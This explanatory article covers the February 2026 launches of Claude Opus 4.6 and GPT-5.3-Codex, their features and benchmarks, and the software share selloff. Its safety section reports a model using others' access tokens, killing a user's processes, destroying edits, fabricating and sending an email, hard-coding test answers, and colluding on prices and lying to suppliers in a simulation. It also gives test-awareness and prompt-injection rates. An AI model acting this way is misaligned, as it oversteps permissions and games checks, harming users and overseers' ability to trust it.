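# Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and the fall in software shares of February 2026

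## Software subscriptions, coding agents and the days before 5 February 2026

On 5 February 2026 the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, respectively, within about half an hour of each other. Both companies had built their models to carry out long software and office tasks with little supervision. Investors were already selling shares that week in companies that sell software and data to businesses, because they feared that AI systems would soon do much of the work that those companies' customers pay for.

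People have since tended to run the releases and the losses together. The largest losses of that week came first.

### How business software earns its money

Much business software is software as a service, or SaaS, which customers rent by subscription and use over the internet. Salesforce sells programs for keeping track of customers this way, and Workday sells programs for staff records and accounts. SaaS companies have traditionally charged per seat, meaning a fixed fee for each employee who has an account. For example, a firm that bought 1,000 seats at $50 a month each would pay $600,000 a year. When the contract runs out, the firm renews it, changes the number of seats, or leaves.

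Because most customers renew, the vendor begins each year knowing where most of its income will come from. Investors have paid extra for that predictability. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the fund manager Schroders, called the extra a "visibility premium" in Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026), and he thought it was eroding. He also worried that AI tools would hurt per-seat pricing by letting businesses do the same work with fewer staff, who need fewer accounts. If the invented firm keeps the software but cuts the number of people who use it to 700, its bill drops to $420,000, and the vendor loses almost a third of its income from that customer.

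### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot responds to questions with text. Someone who asks it why a spreadsheet formula fails gets a suggested correction, pastes it in, and asks again if it still fails. A coding agent applies and tests the correction itself. It consists of a language model and a program, called the harness, that lets the model open files, run commands and receive the results. Given a task, the agent plans the steps, writes code, runs it, and revises it in response to errors, sometimes for hours.

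Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has uses well beyond programming. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described it as a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. He wrote that it can help with any computer task that running code can achieve, which covers almost anything. Developers took up Claude Code for programming and soon used it for nearly everything else, according to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the post that introduced a version for people who do not program.

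Anthropic released Claude Cowork on 12 January. The user gives it access to a folder, and Claude can then read, edit and create files there, working through a plan and reporting its progress. Anthropic gave modest examples, such as sorting and renaming a folder of downloads, turning a pile of screenshots into a list of expenses, and drafting a report from scattered notes. The company also warned that Claude could delete files if it misread an instruction. At first only subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month could use it, and only on a Mac. Anthropic opened it to its $20 plan on 16 January and to its company plans a week later.

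Early coverage focused on the likely harm to small companies. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that the product could threaten dozens of startups.

On Friday 30 January Anthropic added plugins to Cowork. A plugin is a bundle of files that adapts Cowork to one kind of job, with instructions on how a team likes its work done, connections to the team's data, and ready-made commands. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* describes a sales team's plugin that would connect Claude to the customer database, set out the team's sales process, and offer commands for researching prospects or following up calls. The company published 11 plugins that its own staff had built and used, including ones for legal work, sales, marketing, finance and data analysis. Anyone could copy and alter them. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork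 plugins* (2026) covered them that day as a sign of why investors liked Anthropic.

The legal plugin reviews documents, flags risks and tracks compliance. On its page for the plugin, Anthropic warned that licensed attorneys should review everything it produced. The plugins were instructions and connections for a product already on sale, and did not involve a new model. Anthropic billed them as a fairly minor update, according to *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026).

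### The rout of 3 February

Software shares were already weak. Reinicke, Easton and Ren reported for Bloomberg News, in *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market*, that the iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF, a widely traded fund that follows software shares, lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008. Company results had not helped, as only 71% of the software companies in the S&P 500, the index of 500 large American companies, had so far beaten revenue forecasts that earnings season, compared with 85% for the technology sector. Video-game shares also fell in the last week of January, after Google's parent Alphabet began to release Project Genie, a tool that makes immersive worlds from text or image prompts.

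On Tuesday 3 February the decline became a rout. Shares in the credit-data company Experian, the London Stock Exchange Group and RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, fell steeply in London before the American markets opened. According to Easton, Ren and Reinicke in *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services*, traders there pointed to a release on Anthropic's website. RELX lost 14% that day and the Dutch legal publisher Wolters Kluwer about 13%. In the United States the online legal service LegalZoom lost 19.7% and the financial-data company FactSet 10.5%.

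Thomson Reuters, the Canadian owner of the Westlaw legal database, drew the most attention. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* noted that Westlaw and the company's other legal products offer similar capabilities to the new plugin, and that adding generative AI to its products had been a major focus for the company. During Tuesday's trading, Reuters reported that the shares were down nearly 18% and on track for their biggest one-day fall on record. A day later, Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) put Tuesday's loss at nearly 16%. The shares probably recovered slightly before the close, so 16% is the better figure for the day. When Tuesday's loss stood at nearly 18%, the shares were down 33% since New Year, so they had already lost about 18% before that day.

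The selling also spread to managers of private investment funds. Shares in Apollo, Ares, Blackstone, KKR and others fell by between 3% and 11%. Such firms have lent heavily to software companies, and analysts at the investment bank Oppenheimer attributed the drop to worry that weak software companies would struggle with their debts.

On Wednesday 4 February, Thomson Reuters regained nearly 2% and the fund managers recovered a little, but RELX slipped a further 1.3%. In Asia and Australia, where markets were reacting to Tuesday's news, the Indian outsourcing company Infosys dropped 7.1% and the accounting-software maker Xero fell as much as 16%. The S&P 500's software and services index edged down, its sixth fall in a row. Reuters reported that investors who usually buy after a sharp drop in technology shares stayed away.

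Press accounts of these days use several measures of the loss, often without saying what each one covers.

| Loss | What it covers | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| about $285 billion | software, financial-services and asset-management shares | 3 February | Reinicke and colleagues |
| 6% | a Goldman Sachs basket of US software shares | 3 February | Reinicke and colleagues |
| 4.6% | the iShares software fund | 3 February | Reinicke and colleagues |
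| nearly 4% | S&P 500 software and services index | 3 February | Reuters |
| 0.73% | the same index | 4 February | Reuters |
| about $830 billion, or nearly 13% | the same index | six sessions, 28 January to 4 February | Reuters |
| 26% | the same index | from its October peak to 4 February | Reuters |

The two dollar figures overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. The $285 billion is the loss for a single day and includes lenders and data companies as well as software companies. The $830 billion covers only the members of one index, over six trading days including that Tuesday. Some headlines rounded the $830 billion up to a trillion. ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* paired that figure with a fall of "nearly 5%", which is roughly the index's loss for Tuesday and Wednesday alone.

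Less of the larger sum was due to the plugins than the headlines suggested. The index lost nearly 13% over the six sessions and a little under 5% of that on 3 and 4 February, so roughly two-thirds of the fall had happened by the close on Monday, 2 February. The first two sessions, 28 and 29 January, ended before Anthropic had released any plugin. The $285 billion is easier to connect with Anthropic, because the selling started with legal and data companies and traders named the plugin while they were selling. There was other news that day too, since the advertising group Publicis, which fell more than 9%, had just published its results.

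The fall in share prices also followed the legal plugin's release less closely than some accounts suggest. *Wall Street is convinced AI will kill SaaS* (Kahn, 2026) dates the plugin to 2 February and the $285 billion loss to the following 24 hours. But Anthropic's list of 30 January already included the plugin, so investors had a full day's trading on Monday in which to react before the rout on Tuesday. AI for lawyers was not new either. Startups such as Harvey and Legora had been selling it for some time, and investors had valued Harvey at $5 billion the previous June. Reinicke and colleagues explained that Anthropic was different because it builds the underlying models itself. Legora depends on models from developers like Anthropic, which was now offering legal tools directly.

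Many people thought the market had overreacted. On the day of the rout, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea that AI would replace software "illogical." Mike Archibald, a portfolio manager in Toronto, told Reuters that "sometimes the market just shoots first and asks questions later." In *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (Zahn, 2026), Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, said he was impressed by the technology but did not expect large companies to leave their usual vendors because of it.

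The episode became known as the "SaaSpocalypse". The word was in print by 6 February, when Nolan spelled it "SaaSapocalypse", and it came to mean both Tuesday's fall and the whole decline of software shares that winter. This loose usage may have contributed to the common mistake of attributing the $285 billion loss to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two days after the loss. Reuters' *Anthropic releases AI upgrade as market punishes software stocks* correctly reported on the day of the release that the model arrived "days after" Anthropic's earlier products had helped to start the selling.

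### The morning of 5 February

Threads on Hacker News, a forum where programmers post and discuss links, are good first-hand evidence that Anthropic's model came out before OpenAI's. A user, HellsMaddy (2026), posted Anthropic's announcement in *Claude Opus 4.6* at 5:38 p.m., and the thread on OpenAI's model, Hacker News' *GPT-5.3-Codex*, began at 6:08 p.m. These times appear to be in UTC, which makes them 9:38 and 10:08 a.m. in San Francisco. A commenter supported that reading four minutes into the OpenAI thread by remarking that Anthropic had released its model before 10 a.m.

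So Anthropic announced first, by roughly half an hour. The gap could be several minutes shorter or longer, because someone has to notice an announcement before posting a link to it.

Many people saw OpenAI's release as a response to Anthropic's. OpenAI could at most have chosen the timing in response, because no company trains and tests a model in thirty minutes. The newsletter Latent Space's *OpenAI and Anthropic go to war* (2026) called the launches "synced" and dismissed the idea of coincidence. On Hacker News, some users thought that OpenAI had held its model back until Anthropic released its own. Another suspected that Anthropic had hurried to avoid publishing a comparison with GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* compares its model with the older GPT-5.2 instead.

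These were guesses by outsiders, and they cannot be confirmed or ruled out from the times on Hacker News. OpenAI may have already planned its launch for that morning, or it may have had the launch ready and brought it forward; a gap of half an hour is consistent with both. It is safer to call the two releases rival launches than to call the second a response to the first.

Both companies presented their models as tools for office work as well as programming. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* mentions making slide decks and analyzing spreadsheets, and software investors had worried all week about AI doing this kind of work. HellsMaddy posted the link to Anthropic's announcement at 12:38 p.m. New York time, three hours after the stock market there opened.

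## Claude Opus 4.6: what Anthropic released and reported

Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded Opus 4.5 as Anthropic's flagship model, at the same basic price. In its announcement, Anthropic said the new model plans more carefully, works for longer on its own and catches more of its own mistakes. Most of the supporting evidence is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document of more than 200 pages on the model's abilities and safety tests, nearly all of which Anthropic ran itself.

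### Features for longer tasks

A language model works only from the text in its context window. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are units of text, often parts of words. During a task, the window fills with the user's request, the files the model opens, the results of its commands and its own earlier output. Opus 4.6 was the first Opus model with a window of 1 million tokens, up from the usual 200,000. The larger window was in beta, and Anthropic at first offered it only on its developer platform.

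Suppose a company's billing program handles only dollars, and a developer asks Claude to make it handle any currency. The program's code is 400,000 tokens long.

The agent starts by reading the program. A 200,000-token window could hold only half of it at a time, so the agent might change one file without seeing that another depends on it. A million-token window holds the whole program and leaves 600,000 tokens for further work. In Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, the makers of Devin Review, an agent that checks code, said that large changes had not fitted in 200,000 tokens and that their agent lost track of dependencies between files when it had to read in pieces.

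Then the agent has to plan. Claude models can reason in writing before they answer, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. This helps with hard problems but takes time and tokens. Developers could previously only turn it on or off, but Opus 4.6 added adaptive thinking. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* explains that the model spends reasoning tokens according to how difficult each task seems. In the billing program, choosing the exchange rate for a refund on a year-old invoice would need more thought than renaming a database column.

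Developers can influence how much the model thinks through four effort levels: low, medium, high and max. At high, the default, the model uses extended thinking on most requests. InfoQ's *Claude Opus 4.6 Introduces Adaptive Reasoning and Context Compaction for Long-Running Agents* (2026) presented the new controls partly as a remedy for overthinking. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 could overthink simple tasks, making them slower and more expensive, and recommended medium effort for those tasks.

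As the agent edits files and runs tests, even a large window fills up. Compaction replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction* sets out the steps:

1. The system detects that the conversation has passed a threshold, which is 150,000 tokens unless the developer chooses another.
2. The model writes a summary of the work so far, including the state of the task and the next steps.
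3. The model carries on from the summary, and later requests leave out everything before it.

The developer in the example needs to keep 400,000 tokens of code in context, so they would raise the compaction threshold, perhaps to 800,000. When the agent reaches it, its summary might include that invoices and refunds are finished and that the tax report still fails two tests, but the exact error messages would be lost unless the agent ran the tests again. One customer Anthropic quoted had this problem when debugging with Claude Code: "Then compaction kicks in. Details vanish." So a developer who can afford the larger window has a reason to delay compaction.

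Still, the summaries can be good enough for the model to continue its work. Anthropic tested this with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. It had the model compact its context at 50,000 tokens and varied the total number of tokens it could use on a question. On very hard questions, accuracy kept improving as this limit rose from 1 million to 10 million. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve with a higher limit.

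Finally, the developer could give the billing job to an agent team in Claude Code. One session leads and starts several teammates, each a separate session with its own context window, so the job doesn't have to fit into one. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, teammates claim tasks from a shared list and message each other through a mailbox. One teammate might change the database while another writes tests. If the lead had marked the update to the customers' web pages as dependent on the database change, a third teammate could not claim it until that change was finished. The developer can also message any teammate directly.

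Agent teams use far more tokens than a single session and suit work that divides into independent parts. Anthropic advises against them when steps must be done in order or several agents would edit the same file. It released the feature as a preview, and in autumn 2026 still labelled it experimental and left it off by default. A related setup, in which one agent assigns searches to others, scored 86.6% on BrowseComp, only 2.8 points above the best result for a single agent.

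### What a long request cost

Anthropic charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. For requests of more than 200,000 tokens, the prices rose to $10 and $37.50. TechInformed noted that the higher rates applied to every token in such a request, including the first 200,000.

If the agent read 500,000 tokens and wrote 20,000, the cost was:

- reading: 0.5 million × $10 = $5.00
- writing: 0.02 million × $37.50 = $0.75
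- total: $5.75

At the standard rates, the same request would have cost $3.00. Crossing the threshold nearly doubled the price of a request. Reading 200,000 tokens and writing 20,000 cost $1.50, while reading 210,000 and writing the same amount cost $2.85. Compaction at its default setting of 150,000 tokens therefore also helped customers avoid the higher rates. An agent makes many requests during a job, and each one includes the conversation so far, so a whole job could cost many times as much as one request.

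Anthropic later ended the beta, dropped the higher rates and included the full window in its larger Claude Code subscriptions, where customers had previously paid extra for it. By November 2026 Anthropic classed Opus 4.6 as a legacy model. Dubach (2026) gives 5 February 2027 as the earliest date Anthropic may retire it, and lists its successor, Opus 5.5, at $4 and $20. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, adaptive thinking is always on in that model, and the default effort is medium.

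### Scores at release

Most of the February 2026 scores come from runs at max effort, one level above the default, so they don't reflect how most customers would have used the model. Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the testing programs and analyse results. The company saw no significant risk in this case, but warned that a badly behaved model could distort its own evaluation when used for such work.

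MRCR v2 tests whether a model can find the right passage in a very long conversation. The conversation contains many similar requests, for example several for a poem on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce a particular one of the poems, such as the second or the fourth. The hardest version has eight such passages. The score measures how closely the model's answer matches the right one. On conversations of roughly 500,000 to 1 million tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% when tested by outsiders.

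Anthropic chose Sonnet 4.5 for the comparison because Opus 4.5 had no window of that size. Sonnet was easy to beat here. It did even worse on texts half as long or shorter, scoring 10.8%, so it struggled with the task itself and not just the length. The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 is stronger evidence for Opus 4.6. On those shorter texts, Opus 4.6 scored 93%, while GPT-5.2 scored 70% by OpenAI's own count and 64% by an outside one.

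Working out how a large number of passages connect is harder than finding one of them. Anthropic also tested this with GraphWalks, in which the text describes a network of linked points and the model has to list every point a given number of steps from a starting point. At the full length of about a million tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 38.7 out of 100 at max effort, against 25.6 for Sonnet 4.5. A developer who loads an entire program into the context window needs the model to find passages and trace the connections between them, since a change in one file can affect another through several links.

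Terminal-Bench 2.0, from Stanford University and the Laude Institute, has 89 practical tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic ran each task 15 times, and Opus 4.6 completed 65.4% of the runs. At low effort it completed 55.1% and wrote 40% fewer tokens, which could save a customer a good deal of money.

The harness also affected the scores. GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI's previous coding model, scored 57.5% in the harness that Anthropic used and 64.7% in OpenAI's own. Opus 4.6 was therefore ahead by nearly eight points or by less than one, depending on which harness GPT-5.2-Codex used. Anthropic claimed the top score on this test, but OpenAI published a higher one for GPT-5.3-Codex about half an hour later.

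The gains over Opus 4.5 were uneven:

| Test | What the model has to do | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | complete tasks by typing commands | 65.4% | 59.8% | 64.7% (GPT-5.2-Codex) |
| SWE-bench Verified | fix real faults in open-source software | 80.8% | 80.9% | 80.0% (GPT-5.2) |
| OpenRCA | find the cause of failures in company systems | 34.9% | 26.9% | none given |
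| OSWorld-Verified | use a computer by mouse and keyboard | 72.7% | 66.3% | none given |
| MCP-Atlas | choose and combine software tools | 59.5% | 62.3% | 60.6% (GPT-5.2) |
| Finance Agent | research company filings | 60.7% | 55.2% | 56.6% (GPT-5.1) |

Opus 4.6 was no better than its predecessor at fixing isolated faults, and slightly worse at combining tools. It scored 62.7% on the tool test at high effort, and less when it was set to think more. It improved most clearly on tasks that take many steps or a wide search. One of these is OpenRCA, which requires finding the causes of failures in 68.5 gigabytes of records from telecom, banking and online-shopping systems. Opus 4.6 still fully identified the cause in only 117 of 335 cases.

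GDPval-AA is the benchmark closest to the office work investors were worried about. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs it on 220 tasks from a set that OpenAI assembled, covering 44 occupations in nine industries. The models have to produce professional work such as reports, slide decks and spreadsheets. A judge compares two models' work on the same task without knowing which model produced which, and the results of many comparisons give each model an Elo rating, as in chess.

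Opus 4.6 was rated about 144 points above GPT-5.2. If *d* is the difference between two ratings, the higher-rated model should win this share of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 144 points, the exponent is −144/400, or −0.36. Ten to the power of −0.36 is about 0.437, and 1 divided by 1.437 is about 0.70, so the judge should prefer Opus 4.6's work about 70% of the time. For its 190-point lead over Opus 4.5, the same formula gives about 75%.

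The 70% win rate over GPT-5.2 compares one model with another, and one would still win if both made a poor spreadsheet. The rate does not measure how often a client or manager would have accepted the work, which matters more to a business deciding whether it still needs the people or software it pays for.

### Spreadsheets, slides and financial research

ITPro wrote that Opus 4.6 was meant to complete long business tasks in a single attempt and produce better documents, presentations and spreadsheets than earlier Claude models. Anthropic updated its office products alongside the model. Claude in Excel could now plan before acting, work out a structure for untidy data, and make several connected changes in one pass. Anthropic also launched Claude in PowerPoint as a preview for Max, Team and Enterprise subscribers. It read a company's slide templates and fonts so that new slides matched the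 old ones. A user could, for example, organise sales figures in Excel and then have Claude turn them into a presentation.

The system card's finance section includes results from Finance Agent, a public test by Vals AI in which models answer questions by researching the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Vals AI ran the test itself and found that Opus 4.6 answered 60.7% of the questions correctly, the best result so far. Because nearly four in ten answers were wrong, an analyst would have had to check them all.

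Anthropic also built a broader test of its own, Real-World Finance, from about 50 tasks in investment banking, private equity, hedge funds and corporate finance. Around 80% call for spreadsheets, such as a model of a debt-financed takeover. The rest call for slide decks and written documents, such as a pitch to investors or a checklist for examining a company before buying it. Opus 4.6 did better than any earlier Claude model, but Anthropic gave no scores for competitors, and no outsider had validated the test. The test does not cover accounting or regulatory compliance. It also scores a single attempt, whereas most analysts go back and forth with such tools. Anthropic warned that people should review the model's output before using it, particularly when much depends on it.

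Analysts buy data and research tools from companies such as FactSet for much of this work, and some of those companies' shares fell again on the day of the release.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Anthropic's most ambitious demonstration was a compiler, a program that translates the code programmers write into instructions a processor can carry out. Compilers normally take experts a long time to write. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how he had 16 agents write one for C, the language used for much of the world's basic software. He wanted it to be able to compile the Linux operating system.

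Carlini ran each agent in a loop that started a new Claude Code session whenever the last one ended. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and merged its changes into a shared copy. To claim a job, an agent created a text file with the job's name, and the system made any other agent that tried to claim the same job choose another. This arrangement was cruder than the teams that Anthropic released in Claude Code, because it had no lead agent and the agents could not send each other messages. Carlini gave some agents special duties, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

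By his account, he wrote none of the compiler himself. Most of his effort went into tests and feedback, because an unsupervised agent will solve the wrong problem if doing so passes the tests. He kept the tests' output short so that it would not fill the context window. He also gave the agents a fast option that ran only a small sample of the tests, since they would otherwise spend hours on testing.

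The agents could no longer divide the work when they reached Linux. Until then, each could work on a different failing test or small program. Compiling Linux was a single task, so all 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. To solve this, Carlini had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of Linux and left a random selection of files to the new compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to be in those files, and each agent could look for a different fault.

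The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, at a total cost of just under $20,000, or about $10 a session. That many tokens would have cost $13,500 at standard rates and $25,250 at the rates for long requests, so the total is plausible for a mixture of the two. It excludes Carlini's own time. He judged the total to be a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself.

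The compiler was about 100,000 lines of code in the programming language Rust. It could compile a working version of Linux for three families of processor, and large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It passed 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites, and it could compile and run the video game Doom. Carlini had given earlier models the same challenge. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not build any large real program.

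There were several failures:

- On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts up with a short stretch of old-fashioned 16-bit code. The new compiler's version of it was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so it hands this part to GCC.
- The agents had only begun to write the assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program. These were still faulty, and Carlini used GCC's for his demonstration video.
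- The programs it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.
- Towards the end, new features and repairs often broke things that had worked before.

Carlini tried hard to fix these problems but only partly succeeded. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code later that month. Willison reported in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that Lattner was generally impressed and likened the code to "a competent textbook implementation".

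A compiler is a favourable case for unsupervised agents. C has an exact definition, people have spent decades writing tests for it, and GCC was available for comparison. Carlini called the work a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access, but Anthropic had trained the model on public web data, which probably included the code of existing compilers. A company that wants new billing software has far fewer tests and often no finished version to compare it with, so somebody would have to decide what the software should do and how to check that it does. Carlini was uneasy about programmers deploying software they had never personally checked.

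### Safety tests for unsupervised work

An agent that works alone for hours has more chances to do something its user would have forbidden. Anthropic looked for such conduct in an automated behavioural audit. Another model played the users and tools in about 770 scenarios, each run three times, and a model scored the transcripts for deception, flattery, cooperation with misuse and other faults. Opus 4.6 did about as well overall as Opus 4.5 and refused fewer harmless requests than any other recent Claude model.

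The audit is less reassuring if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, showed Opus 4.6 pairs of conversations and asked which one was a test. The model answered correctly 80% of the time, against 72% for Opus 4.5. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found nothing seriously wrong in preliminary work, but declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and estimated that this awareness improved its behaviour only modestly.

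Anthropic's own staff saw some of the clearest problems when they used the model in their daily work:

- An employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, where it was not logged in. It found a colleague's access token, a kind of password, and used that, although it had recognised that the token belonged to someone else.
- In another case it needed a search tool that it did not have. It found a token for the messaging service Slack and posted a question in a public channel from its user's account.
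- To stop one process that it believed was broken, it shut down all of that user's processes on the system.
- It destroyed changes that a user had already made to some code.

Anthropic's automated monitor checked about a tenth of the model's actions in Claude Code during this period and found such incidents only occasionally. In a new set of more than 100 coding scenarios, Opus 4.6 was more careful than Opus 4.5 about commands that could destroy work. Extra instructions made it even more careful, and Anthropic changed Claude Code accordingly.

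Instructions helped less when the model worked through a screen, mouse and keyboard. In one test it was asked to forward an email that did not exist, and it sometimes made up the email and sent it. It did this kind of thing more often than earlier models, even when Anthropic had told it not to. In coding tasks that Anthropic had made impossible, Opus 4.6 used a trick, such as writing the expected answers into the program, in 50% of runs instead of saying the task could not be done. When it was explicitly asked not to, the rate fell to 23%. The rates for Opus 4.5 were 55% and 35%.

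Opus 4.6 showed other faults when told to pursue a single goal. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had it run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500 and instructions to do whatever it took to maximise profits. The model finished with $8,017.59, above the previous record of $5,478.20. It also agreed on prices with competitors, lied to suppliers, and promised a customer a $3.50 refund that it then considered not paying. Anthropic advised developers to be more careful with such instructions than they had been with earlier models.

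An agent may also read instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or other text, such as an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. This is called prompt injection. In coding tasks, none of the attacks in Anthropic's test worked, even when the attacker had 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through the screen, the attacker succeeded at least once in 200 attempts for 57% of its goals, even with all of Anthropic's protections in place. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use, because the test made the hidden instructions easy to come across.

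Anthropic took further precautions because of the model's skill at finding weaknesses in software. The model scored close to 100% on one of Anthropic's standard cybersecurity tests, and the company said its existing tests could no longer measure progress in this area. Anthropic built six new probes, which detect harmful responses, to track different kinds of misuse, and said it might later block such use as it happens. It also judged the risk of the model deliberately undermining people's work to be low.

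Anthropic released Opus 4.6 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections in its policy for managing severe risks. The next threshold for automated research applies to a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic once thought would settle whether a model had reached this threshold, so the company relied mainly on the judgement of its staff. None of the 16 employees it surveyed believed the model could do all of such a researcher's job with the tools available then or soon afterwards, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful ones.

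## GPT-5.3-Codex: what OpenAI released and reported

OpenAI uses the name Codex for both its coding agent and the models it trains to run that agent. Before February 2026, its customers chose between GPT-5.2-Codex, which specialised in programming, and GPT-5.2, which had broader professional knowledge. GPT-5.3-Codex combined the two. OpenAI said Codex had gone from writing and reviewing code to doing "nearly anything developers and professionals can do on a computer," but its own test results only partly support this.

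### Redirecting an agent while it works

Users could now redirect the agent during a task. The developer from the last section, who wants a billing program to handle any currency, might see Codex report halfway through that it is also converting the amounts on old invoices. The developer could type that issued invoices must stay as they are, and the agent would change course without losing what it had learned about the program. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted several users who valued this. He thought it gave Codex an advantage on long tasks, because a message sent to Claude Code mid-task in effect interrupted it.

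OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to destroy data when they came across a user's edits to the files they were working on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained the new model with a simulated user who kept making conflicting changes, and rewarded it for leaving those changes alone. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's models had gone from avoiding destructive actions 66% of the time to 76% and now 88%, which means the latest still failed to avoid them in about one case in eight. By default, Codex also has no network access and can change files only in the project it is working on.

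OpenAI said the model ran 25% faster for Codex users and credited improvements to its infrastructure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model needed less than half as many tokens as GPT-5.2-Codex for the same tasks. If both figures hold, the agent spends less than 40% as much time writing as before (0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4). It still spends the same amount of time waiting for tests to run.

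To demonstrate long unsupervised work, OpenAI had the model build a racing game and a diving game. The model worked through millions of tokens with only stock prompts such as "fix the bug" and "improve the game", which left what counted as an improvement up to the model. A payroll program has to meet requirements set by someone else, so the games are weak evidence of how well the model can write business software.

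### Uneven gains

OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex at xhigh, the highest of its four effort settings, and published these scores:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (public set) | make changes to real software projects | 56.8% | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | complete tasks by typing commands | 77.3% | 64.0% | 62.2% |
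| OSWorld-Verified | use a desktop computer by sight | 64.7% | 38.2% | 37.9% |
| GDPval | produce professional work in 44 occupations | 70.9% | none given | 70.9% |
| Capture the flag | break into test systems to find hidden text | 77.6% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| SWE-Lancer IC Diamond | do freelance programming jobs | 81.4% | 76.0% | 74.6% |

OpenAI prefers SWE-Bench Pro to the older SWE-bench Verified because it covers four programming languages instead of one and its problems are less likely to have appeared in models' training data. The company called its result a new industry high, though the gain was only 0.4 points. Mowshowitz pointed out that scores on this test vary with who runs it.

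The 13.3-point rise on Terminal-Bench means GPT-5.3-Codex solved about 12 more of the 89 tasks, which put it well ahead of Opus 4.6. Part of the rise may come from the harness, which OpenAI had tuned for the new model and which had already affected GPT-5.2-Codex's score.

The largest gain was on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can carry out ordinary office tasks on a desktop computer by looking at the screen. GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 65%, up from about 38% for GPT-5.2-Codex. People score about 72%, and Opus 4.6 had already reached 72.7%.

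Combining the two older models cannot explain these jumps, because both had scored about 38% on OSWorld-Verified and a little over 60% on Terminal-Bench. OpenAI must have improved how the model operates a computer, through training, the harness or both. GPT-5.3-Codex was about as good as its predecessors at changing existing code. The system card also reports that all three models did about equally well on Monorepo-Bench, in which models try to reproduce changes that people made to a large collection of OpenAI's own code.

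GDPval is OpenAI's own test of office work and supplies the tasks for GDPval-AA. The score is the share of tasks on which graders judged the model's work at least as good as a professional's. GPT-5.3-Codex got the same score as GPT-5.2, which had run at a lower effort setting. That fits OpenAI's description of a coding model with GPT-5.2's professional knowledge added. It also means the result most relevant to investors' fears had not changed since GPT-5.2. The tasks are also well specified, so someone has already decided what the client needs.

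### "Instrumental in creating itself"

The most quoted sentence of the announcement was that GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model that "was instrumental in creating itself." OpenAI gave these examples:

- Researchers used Codex to monitor and debug the training run, follow patterns during training, propose fixes, and build tools for comparing the model's behaviour with that of earlier ones.
- Engineers used it to adapt the harness, find faults in how the harness presented text to the model, and work out why the system was reusing too little of the text it had already processed.
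- One researcher wanted to know how much more the model got done per turn in early testing. It wrote simple text-matching rules to spot clarifying questions and pleased or displeased replies, ran them over all the session logs, and reported its conclusion.
- A data scientist built new data pipelines with the model, and Codex summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes.
- During the launch, the model adjusted the number of processors in use as traffic rose and fell.

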